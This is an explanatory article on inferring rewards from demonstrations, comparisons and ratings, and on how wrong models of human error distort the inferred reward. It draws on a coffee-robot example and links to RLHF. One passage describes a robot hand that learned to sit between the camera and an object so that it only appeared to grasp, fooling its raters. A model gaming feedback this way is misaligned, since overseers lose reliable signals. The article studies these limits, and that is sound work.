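# Inverse reinforcement learning from limited human feedback

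## Inferring a reward from actions, comparisons and ratings

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use chess as an example where the reward is easy to specify, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has comparable numbers for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

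For tasks like these, the reward values have to come from people, whose time is limited. A learner (the program that infers the reward) may get a few recordings of the task done well, some judgements about which of two attempts was better, and a few ratings or thumbs-up clicks. Chatbot developers rely on the same kind of inference when they train a model on human preferences. Every method for inferring a reward from this limited feedback needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, because a careful person and someone clicking at random can give the same few responses.

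### A robot carrying coffee

Take a robot that carries a cup of coffee across an office, past a person at a desk. The state is everything that matters at a given moment: where the robot is, where the person sits, how full the cup is. The actions are the moves open to the robot, such as rolling forward, turning or stopping. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Suppose the reward is 10 for delivering the coffee, −1 for every second on the way, and −w for every second within arm's reach of the person, where a spill would scald. The return is the total over the whole trip. (Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a little below 1 per step. The example leaves it out.)

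The direct route takes six seconds, two of them within reach of the person, so its return is 10 − 6 − 2w, or 4 − 2w. A detour takes nine seconds and never comes near anyone, so its return is 1. The value of w determines which route is better.

The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the route. A colleague steers the robot along the detour. If the colleague makes no mistakes, the detour must be at least as good as the direct route, which means that w is at least 1.5. A w of 2 and a w of 200 explain the demonstration equally well, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, under which all routes tie. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and each of the early methods had to handle this ambiguity.

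### Three early formulations

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and asked which rewards would make it so. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their condition: in every state, swapping the observed action for another one and then returning to the observed policy must never raise the expected return. In matrix form this is (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, where R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative. Many rewards can satisfy this condition, including the all-zero reward. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred the one with the widest total gap between the observed action and the next best, under a cap on the size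 of rewards, and added a penalty that keeps most rewards at zero. Standard linear programming then finds the answer quickly. But Ng and Russell themselves call these preferences heuristics, and nothing in the data supports them. With the coffee robot, preferring a wide gap would push w up to the cap, only because a larger w makes the detour look better.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed only for behaviour as good as the expert's, whether or not the learner finds the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features (for the robot, seconds elapsed and seconds within reach), so a policy's return is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A learner whose totals are close to the expert's therefore gets a return close to the expert's, whatever the weights are. The algorithm starts with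 an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is small enough, it stops. Otherwise, it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee success grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states. In a highway simulation, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policies reproduced every style. Most of the learned weights made sense, but for the style in which the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the weight on collisions was slightly positive.

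Real people are less consistent than an optimal expert, so there may be no single reward that makes a recorded driver look optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) therefore modeled the expert's behavior as a probability distribution over paths. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrated feature totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the totals require. The probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its return, so equally good paths are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more likely. The learner fits the reward weights to maximize the probability of the recorded paths. The researchers used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles and split into about 13,000 trips. On trips held back for testing, the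 predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route.

Ziebart and colleagues also showed that a model's predictions depend on whether it puts randomness over whole paths or at each junction. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. With randomness over whole paths, each road gets a third of the traffic. Some earlier models put the randomness at each junction, which gives the separate road half the traffic and the other two a quarter each. Those models can even rank a worse route as more likely than the best one. The reward inferred from the same drivers could therefore differ between the two kinds of model.

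A successor called maximum causal entropy copes better with actions whose results are uncertain. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described it as the most popular formulation in the field. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

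### Cheaper signals than a demonstration

Driving is one of the few tasks that provide demonstrations without extra work, because drivers make their trips anyway and their phones record them. For most other tasks, someone has to guide the robot arm or write the model answer, and doing that well takes skill and time. People can also judge some tasks that they can't perform. In an example from The Gradient, a simulated figure learns to run. Anyone can see whether it runs properly, but hardly anyone could specify how its joints should move.

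Language models partly fit the same framework. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown, because nobody has a formula for helpfulness. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those judgements, and the predictions then serve as the reward for training the model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes the method's appeal to the fact that recognising good behaviour is often easier than producing it. The paper also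 discusses the drawbacks of each kind of judgement.

Comparisons are the least demanding kind of feedback. The person sees two routes for the coffee robot and picks one. The choice shows which route the person prefers but not by how much, and this can mislead. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1 to the rater. Another is worth 10, but the rater recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise judges it worthless. Most comparisons will favour the first kind, although the second is worth more on average.

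A rating scores one item on its own, such as four out of five for a route, and can express how good that item is. Rating also takes more effort, because the rater has to decide what a four means and use it consistently. Raters differ in how they use the scale, and the order in which they see the items affects their scores.

With a correction, the person takes hold of the robot and pushes it away from the desk. This shows the direction of improvement as well as the fault, but it takes more effort and some skill. A stop command requires neither. It shows that the robot's next action would have been worse than standing still, but not which part of the action was the problem. Pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button afterward takes even less effort. Studies of people training machines found that they press according to how the machine did relative to what they expected, so a mediocre trip may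 earn a thumbs-up for a clumsy robot but not for a skilled one. A naive learner would miss this and add +1 or −1 to the total reward for each press.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a single formula for these seemingly different signals. For each signal, it identifies what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for. This turns every signal into a choice between behaviours, each of which has a return. The options and behaviours for the coffee robot are as follows.

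| Signal | Options open to the person | What the choice implies, if the person makes no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have steered | The steered route is at least as good as all the others |
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The chosen route is at least as good as the other |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The route bent by this push is at least as good as the routes other pushes would have produced |
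| Stop command | Stop the robot, or do nothing | Halting here is at least as good as carrying on |
| Reaction button | Thumb up, or thumb down | Up: the trip was at least as good as the person expected. Down: the expected trip was at least as good |

Ratings on a longer scale are harder to model as choices among options. A learning algorithm can treat each grade as an option, but it must then define what behaviour a "three" stands for. Methods for ratings differ mainly in how they define this.

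People do make mistakes, so the choice has to be probabilistic. Jeon and colleagues use noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. If r(c) is the return of the behaviour that option c stands for, the probability that the person picks c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit the mistakes vanish, and each choice becomes a hard constraint of the kind in the table's last column, like the bound of 1.5 on w.

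With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the difference in their returns. The person is equally likely to pick either option when the returns are equal, and the chance of picking the worse one falls rapidly as the difference grows.

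Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for someone who settles for "good enough". If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain distance of the best, the formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, but the choices look random to an analyst who can't see everything the person sees. The noise in these models comes from the analyst's missing information, not from the person's mistakes. An analyst could reduce missing information by measuring more, but slips of attention would remain. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models of behaviour in the field (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy), observes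 that all three treat the person as optimal apart from some noise, and concludes that they will be wrong in most situations.

The shared formula still has practical uses. A learner can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, two comparisons and a stop command, each with its own β, and infer a single reward from all of them, provided that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request next. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were best to request early, when the learner knew little, and comparisons became better later, for fine adjustment. This makes sense because a demonstration shows a preference for one behavior over many alternatives, while a comparison shows a preference over only one.

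The weak point of inferring a reward from a choice is that the learner may not know which options the person considered. A comparison shows the options on the screen, but the learner has to guess them for a demonstration or a stop command. A wrong guess can make the inferred reward wrong even if the person chose perfectly. For example, a colleague demonstrating a route may have taken a detour only because the direct route never came to mind.

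### How many answers are enough

The coffee robot example shows the effect of β. Suppose there are two candidate rewards. The cautious one has w = 2.5, which gives the detour a return of 1 and the direct route a return of −1. The hasty one has w = 0.5, which gives the detour a return of 1 and the direct route a return of 3. In both cases, the better route leads by 2. The learner initially considers the two rewards equally likely. It shows a person both routes, and the person picks the detour.

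With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a probability of 88% if the cautious reward is the true one, and 12% if the hasty one is. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two, about 7.4 to 1, so the cautious reward now stands at 88%. A second answer in favour of the detour multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, or 98%. Two clicks have all but settled the matter. (Had the second answer gone the other way, the two would have cancelled and left the learner where it started.)

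If β is 0.25 instead, the same person facing the same gap of 2 picks the better route only 62% of the time, and each agreeing answer multiplies the odds by only 1.65. One answer brings the probability of the cautious reward to 62%, two bring it to 73%, and eight bring it to 98%. In general, the logarithm of the odds rises by 2β with every agreeing answer, so a person with a quarter of the β has to give four times as many agreeing answers to reach the same probability. The two clicks alone are not enough to determine β, so the amount of feedback needed depends on the β we assume.

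A learner that assumes the wrong β may stop asking questions too soon or ask more than it needs to. If it assumes 1 and the truth is 0.25, it will stop after two agreeing answers, 98% sure, and will be wrong about 27% of the time. If it assumes 0.25 and the truth is 1, it will ask six unnecessary questions. Both values are plausible. Casper and colleagues report that in three well-known projects on language models, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers on 63% to 77% of items. Two independent people with β = 1 would agree 79% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2, and two with β = 0.25 would agree 53% of the time. The reported rates fall between these two figures, though the comparison assumes that all the disagreement is noise.

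### What the formula takes for granted

That "if" is one of several. To trust the 98%, a learner has to assume all of the following about the people who answered.

- Their mistakes are random. Slips then fall on both sides and more answers wash them out. A shared bias does the opposite, since eight people with the same blind spot will give eight agreeing answers. Casper and colleagues mention raters who, when looking for text that obeys certain constraints, drift towards evasive answers with little in them.
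- The rate of mistakes is known. Somebody has to choose β, or estimate it, and a single value has to serve for easy and hard questions alike.
- They judge by total reward. A person might instead go by how the trip ended, or by how far it fell short of the best the robot could have done. The reaction button, with its hidden comparison to what the person expected, already breaks this rule if the learner reads the press as plain reward.
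- They see everything relevant and attend to it. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from people watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene. It learned to place itself in the line of sight between the viewer and the object, because from there it seemed to be grasping. Seeing is not sufficient either: people checking a model's summaries, with no time limit, missed more than half of the critical errors.
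- Their standards are stable. The w behind Monday's answers has to be the w behind Friday's, though people change their minds, and a rater who has sat through a hundred bad answers may be grateful for a middling one.
- Raters are interchangeable. Pooling everyone's answers into one reward treats a difference of opinion as a slip by one of the parties. If six people in ten want the detour and four want their coffee hot, the learner will find a single, rather unreliable person who prefers the detour.
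- Silence carries no message. A learner that counts only button presses takes the people who pressed nothing to be no different from those who did. Yet doing nothing is one of the two options behind a stop command, and there it means "carry on". Jeon and colleagues go further and treat the choice of signal as evidence too: someone who hits the off switch has decided against a gentle push. After a chatbot's answer, an untouched button could mean contentment or indifference, or a user who has given up and left.

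## Proofs about what can be inferred from people who make mistakes

Suppose that everything the learner assumes about the colleague steering the coffee robot is correct, and that it can watch the colleague for as long as it likes. It still can't find a unique reward, because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Doubling all the numbers is one such change, since the better route stays better. (For a noisily rational person, doubling the reward looks the same as doubling β, so the learner can separate the two only if it already knows one of them.)

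Potential shaping is another way to change the reward without changing which policies are best. If the robot gets 5 points for entering the corridor and loses 5 when it leaves, no route gains on any other. In general, we can pick any number Φ(s) for each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trip the added terms cancel, apart from the one for the starting state, which all policies share.

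Rewards can also move between the possible outcomes of a single action, as long as their average stays the same. If one sharp turn in ten spills the coffee, a penalty of 10 per spill lowers the robot's average reward by as much as a penalty of 1 per sharp turn.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this list is complete. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays in the same office, because all these rewards lead to the same choices there.

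Demonstrations in one environment can fit more than one reward, and learning the wrong one can do harm once the environment changes. For example, a person carrying an open cup may avoid sharp turns, which a robot could explain by a penalty for spilling or a penalty for sharp turns. If the cup then gets a lid, a robot that learned the first penalty will turn sharply whenever this saves time, while one that learned the second will keep avoiding sharp turns for no reason. Demonstrations in one environment cannot rule this out under any of the standard models of behaviour, even if the model is correct. The remedy is to watch the person in several environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two sufficiently different ones can be enough. Their method chooses the environments, and in simulations it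 needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

### An unknown kind of irrationality

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how a person turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R), but sees it perfectly in every state, so further observation can't help.

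Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone excludes no reward, because for any reward R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed policy. Using a theorem by Everitt and others, they add that for any policy the learner then adopts, there is a reward that fits the behaviour under which the policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under the worst reward.

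A common remedy for this sort of problem is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward together. But some absurd explanations are very short. The following four interpretations of the colleague's steering all predict it perfectly.

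| Reading | Reward | Planner | A robot that maximises this reward will |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | R | p, with all the colleague's real biases | do what the colleague wants |
| Everything was intended | 1 for whatever action the colleague takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | copy the colleague, slips included |
| Nothing matters | 0 everywhere | Produces this policy whatever the reward | do anything at all |
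| The colleague is contrary | −R | Treats any reward as p would treat its opposite | do the opposite of what the colleague wants |

To see why simplicity doesn't pick out the true reading, start from any planner and reward that fit. One short instruction applies the planner to the reward and gives the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into "everything was intended" or "nothing matters". These two readings can therefore be at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation there is. The contrary reading needs only two changes of sign, so its length is almost the same as that of the true one. (All this holds for reasonable programming languages. Somebody could design a language that encodes the true reading as a single character, but they would have to know the answer first.)

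Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true reading is much longer than the absurd ones, because separating wants from biases takes information that the policy doesn't contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any account of what these people really wanted has to include the size of the distortion for each product, and perhaps for each person. People also disagree about what is rational. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants gave different answers about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture seems plausible, but the case against Occam's razor needs only the result about the contrary reading, which is proved.

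According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the learner needs normative assumptions that no amount of observation can supply, namely beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these already, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. Asking the colleague doesn't solve the problem, because an answer is one more action, and the contrary planner with the reward −R would give the same answer.

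The result is less damaging to the methods in use than it sounds. Noisily rational choice with a positive β is itself a normative assumption, and it rules out the reading that people tend to choose the option they like less. In the Bradley–Terry formula, changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged, so only the convention that β is positive decides between the two readings. Hardly anyone would object to the assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance.

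The reading in which the colleague intended everything is harder to dismiss, because milder versions of it are often true. The colleague may have taken the detour to protect the person at the desk, or only out of habit. Both explanations are consistent with being "roughly rational". The result therefore matters most for attempts to learn a person's wants and errors together from behaviour alone. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions one such attempt, by Shah and others in 2019, which used demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge. A method that fixes the model of errors in advance avoids this difficulty, but the model may be wrong.

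### What a wrong model costs

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that the future of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) depends on how much errors in the model of the person affect the inferred reward. If the error in the reward is roughly proportional to the error in the model, a reasonably accurate model is enough, but if slight errors in the model can ruin the result, "we should probably give up on IRL".

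Skalse and Abate studied what a learner can infer from unlimited data when its model of human behaviour is wrong. The learner looks for a reward that, under its model, would produce exactly the behaviour it observes. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular mismatch with the real behaviour if every reward found this way has the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter version requires every such reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

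The assumption that people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any mismatch. A learner that makes it treats every observed action as the best one, so it interprets every slip as a preference. A learner that assumes noisy rationality correctly identifies the best policies whatever pattern the mistakes follow, as long as in every state the person takes each action at least occasionally and the best action most often. Under the stricter standard, though, noisy rationality is robust only to a wrong β. Maximum causal entropy is likewise robust only to a wrong setting for the amount of randomness, and Skalse and Abate place it between the other two overall.

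The difference between the two standards can affect what the robot does. Suppose the colleague values three routes at 3, 2 and 0, but picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time because the third is an old habit. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will correctly rank the first route highest, but it will wrongly rank the third above the second. If the first route is closed, it will send the robot along the third.

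A wrong β does no harm here because, with unlimited answers, it only stretches or shrinks the reward. It made the learner overconfident in the two-click example because, with only two answers, β determines how soon the learner stops asking.

Skalse and Abate's most worrying result is that nearly every model of behaviour, including those nobody has proposed yet, loses its guarantee if the learner is wrong about either the discount factor or the dynamics (what each action leads to). They find this surprising for the discount factor, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. But their standard is pass or fail, so a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99 fails even if the resulting robot almost never goes wrong. They expect small errors of this kind to lead to similar policies, but they leave the proof to others.

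### From tiny biases to a bound on the error

Hong and colleagues measure the size of errors instead of applying the all-or-nothing standard. The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero if the two agree and grows as they differ more. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, such as w in the coffee example.

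The first result is that even a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward parameters. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of recorded demonstrations and any limit on the model error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person stays within the limit in every state, and their most likely actions are the recorded ones. If the parameters have no upper limit, the learner's error can be arbitrarily large.

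A toy example in their appendix illustrates this. A person sets a knob somewhere between 0 and 1. The reward has one parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher settings more rewarding. The learner sees a single setting of, say, 0.9 and infers a high θ. Now suppose that people behave just as the learner's model assumes, except that those with a θ very close to 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny sliver around 0.9. The sliver is so thin that they still almost never choose a setting in it, so the model is nearly perfect. Yet a setting of exactly 0.9 is now far better evidence for a low θ than for a high one, and the learner's estimate of θ is wrong by almost the whole range.

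This requires a bias that sits on precisely the actions that the learner happened to record. Hong and colleagues think it unlikely in practice, and it is hard to imagine a person who behaves like this. They go on to prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model.

The average on the left is over possible sets of demonstrations, and the average on the right is over the states that the person actually visits, with the reward at its true value. The bound holds under the following conditions.

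- Exactly one reward fits the person's true behaviour best. This sets aside all the ambiguity described earlier.
- The logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, for the real person and for the model. Plotted against any parameter, it has to curve downward everywhere, at least as sharply as the constant c.

Roughly, concavity means that once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. The fixation on the sliver breaks this rule. A simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe also breaks it, so the condition can fail for ordinary reasons too. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically bad reward without noticing.

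The guaranteed limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence halves that limit but lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

The bound also softens the result about discount factors, because it limits the harm from a slightly wrong one. Hong and colleagues show that if a person is more short-sighted than the learner assumes, the divergence is at most a constant times the difference between the two discount factors. But with five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.99, the constant is about 100,000, so the guarantee is useful only when the two discount factors are nearly equal.

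In their experiments, the error in the reward shrank along with the error in the model. Most of these used simulated biases, but one had ten people play a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten together, then mixed more and more of this imitation into a near-optimal model of the player. The inferred position became steadily more accurate. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy, since the model moved straight toward the right answer and the reward had a single parameter. A real attempt to improve a model of people might fix one bias and introduce another.

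### Misjudged noise and people who are still learning

Villin and colleagues also cover demonstrators who are more or less random than the learner assumes. In their setting, a person whose noise level differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like a person with the assumed noise level and a rescaled reward. If the true β is half the assumed one, the learner infers a reward half as large as it should be. More demonstrations do not remove the resulting loss. The upper bound on this loss grows with the square of the mismatch, (true β / assumed β − 1)², so being 50% off allows 25 times as much loss as being 10% off.

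This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that a wrong β was harmless. The results differ because Villin and colleagues deploy a policy that stays somewhat random and balances reward against randomness. Rescaling the reward upsets that balance, but it wouldn't change the behaviour of a robot that simply takes the best action. Rescaling also matters for language models, because developers usually train them to maximise the reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. If the reward is too small, the penalty has too much influence.

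The proof covers only slight mismatches, and the largest mismatch it allows shrinks with the square of the task's length. With the paper's experimental settings of 100 steps per demonstration, that limit is about five parts in a million for a reward of the largest size allowed. The result describes how the loss starts to grow, and the fourfold misjudgement in the two-click example is far too large for the proof to cover.

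A person may also improve while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. The paper analyses two kinds of learning person and reaches almost opposite results for them.

A "no-regret" learner makes mistakes, but their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can easily find the best choice by assuming at every step that the person wants whatever they picked last time. The total loss from following this rule is at most the person's own total loss plus 1. No algorithm can guarantee learning more about the person's preferences than the best choice. If someone picks thrillers from the first day, an observer can't tell whether they love thrillers and hate everything else or like all genres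 equally.

The other kind of person is still discovering the reward and makes noisily rational choices based on estimates that approach the truth. The learner can recover the whole reward by counting how often the person picks each option and taking logarithms. If the person's average error falls as one over the square root of time, the learner's error falls at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

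The difference comes from the mistakes. If a colleague always takes the detour, we can infer only that w is at least 1.5. If the colleague takes the direct route 12% of the time and β is known to be 1, we can infer that the detour is better by about 2. This inference is valid only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern, and the guarantee becomes weak for options the person rarely tries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves point out that noisy rationality is a poor model of limited thinking, because a person would need to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in the right proportions.

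### Comparisons that no single reward can explain

Comparisons have a simpler structure than demonstrations, and it is easier to check whether the Bradley–Terry model fits them. Under this model the odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 4 to 1. Real answers may break this rule or even form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

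Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual fitting procedure then finds the reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer asked people to compare.

Suppose preferences form a circle in which 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the developer asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If the developer asks about A and B eight times as often as about the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, although 70% of people prefer C to A. If the developer instead asks more often about B and C, B ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

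Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is sure to fit when the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate pools. Developers can arrange this by pairing the output of a good generator with that of a bad one. The score of an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is in the winning pool than in the losing one. This score reflects how the developer filled the pools, so a good fit is no evidence that it matches what people want.

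### Average win rates instead of average value

A common reason for a bad fit is that the answers depend on something the learner can't see. Siththaranjan and others proved that, in this case, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count rather than expected utility if all pairs are equally common, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other options, and its expected utility is its average value to the people concerned.

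Suppose the cup has a lid on 60% of days. The raters know whether it does, but the learner doesn't. With the lid on, w is 0, because nothing can spill. Without it, w is 7. Besides the direct route and the detour, there is now a swerve, which takes seven seconds and spends half a second within reach of the person at the desk. The raters make no mistakes and always pick the route that is better that day.

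| Route | Value with lid (60% of days) | Value without lid (40%) | Expected value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | −10 | −1.6 | 60% |
| Swerve | 3 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

The direct route wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two and has the highest average win rate. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the three routes scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27 (with β = 1). A robot trained on these scores will always take the direct route, which is the worst of the three on average and scalds people on days without a lid. The comparisons record that the direct route lost on those days, but not that it lost by 11 points.

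When all pairs are equally common, the best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate equal its observed one. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate because it does better against every rival. The scores therefore rank the options by observed win rate, which is the Borda ranking.

Because these are averages over rivals, the ranking can depend on which other routes are available. Suppose a long loop replaces the swerve. The loop takes twelve seconds and never comes near anyone, so it is worth −2 every day. The detour always beats the loop, so its average win rate rises to 70%, while the direct route's stays at 60%. The fit now ranks the detour above the direct route, although the direct route still beats it on 60% of days and neither route's value has changed.

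The hidden factor could just as well be who the rater is. The numbers are the same if six people in ten never worry about spills and the other four always do.

With enough answers, a learner can use the odds rule to detect that Bradley–Terry doesn't fit them. In the table, the direct route beats the swerve 60% of the time and the swerve beats the detour 60% of the time, so under Bradley–Terry the direct route should beat the detour 69% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. This gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 300 answers on each pair, and a learner with limited feedback will rarely have that many.

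Shi and colleagues show that the problem can be severe even if the judge is always truthful. They started with a small language model that accurately predicted how a simulated robot's push would end. The judge compared pairs of possible outcomes and chose the one closer to what had really happened. Training on these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated situation, because an outcome can win comparisons by resembling the real one without ever happening. More comparisons didn't help. A different fit, which used the same answers but took the judge's rule into account, moved at most 1.4 points. Most pairs in this experiment came from the model's own predictions, so they were not equally common, and in 107 of 153 situations even the Borda ranking no longer held.

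### Camps of raters

Fitting a separate reward to each group of raters could address hidden differences between them, but pairwise comparisons may not be enough to identify the groups. Raheja and Pochhi's survey credits Qin and others with showing that comparisons of two options can't identify types of rater, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. The survey doesn't include the proof.

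If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if everyone is indifferent and clicks at random. Because the data are the same in all three cases, a learner that fits one reward will give the three answers equal reward in each.

Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first ranks B highest, while half the people in the second do. Several comparisons from the same rater would also help if the developer records who gave each answer, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C has in effect ranked all three. The populations are impossible to tell apart only when each person makes a single comparison or the records are anonymous.

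### What the theorems take as given

All these results assume a description of the person and work out what follows, so they cannot show whether the description is true. For example, Skalse and Abate's guarantee for noisy rationality requires that people take the best action most often in every state. People may do this in some tasks and not in others. Skalse and Abate cite measurable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models.

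For example, if most of the spacecraft players misjudge gravity at the same point in the descent, their most common action there is a mistake, and the guarantee no longer applies. A learner that assumes noisy rationality could infer that they wanted to land where they crashed. Hong and colleagues discovered this bias by recording ten people as they played.

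## Simulations in which the person's mistakes are known

A simulated teacher is a program that acts or answers questions according to a known reward, but makes mistakes whose type and size the researcher has chosen. Hong and colleagues could see that their ten players misjudged gravity, but they couldn't control the mistake in this way. The learner sees only the simulated teacher's behaviour. The researcher then compares the inferred reward with the real one to measure the error exactly.

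Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for simulating people with known flaws. First, real people have a mixture of flaws, some of which nobody has described yet, and experimenters can't isolate just one. Second, experimenters can't observe a real person's true reward, and asking the person doesn't help, because interpreting the answer also requires a model of the person.

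The basic experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2022. Simulations from 2025 and 2026 confirm the main advice about β drawn from those experiments, but also show a case in which it fails.

### Flawed planners

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, the standard way to calculate how good a state is:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

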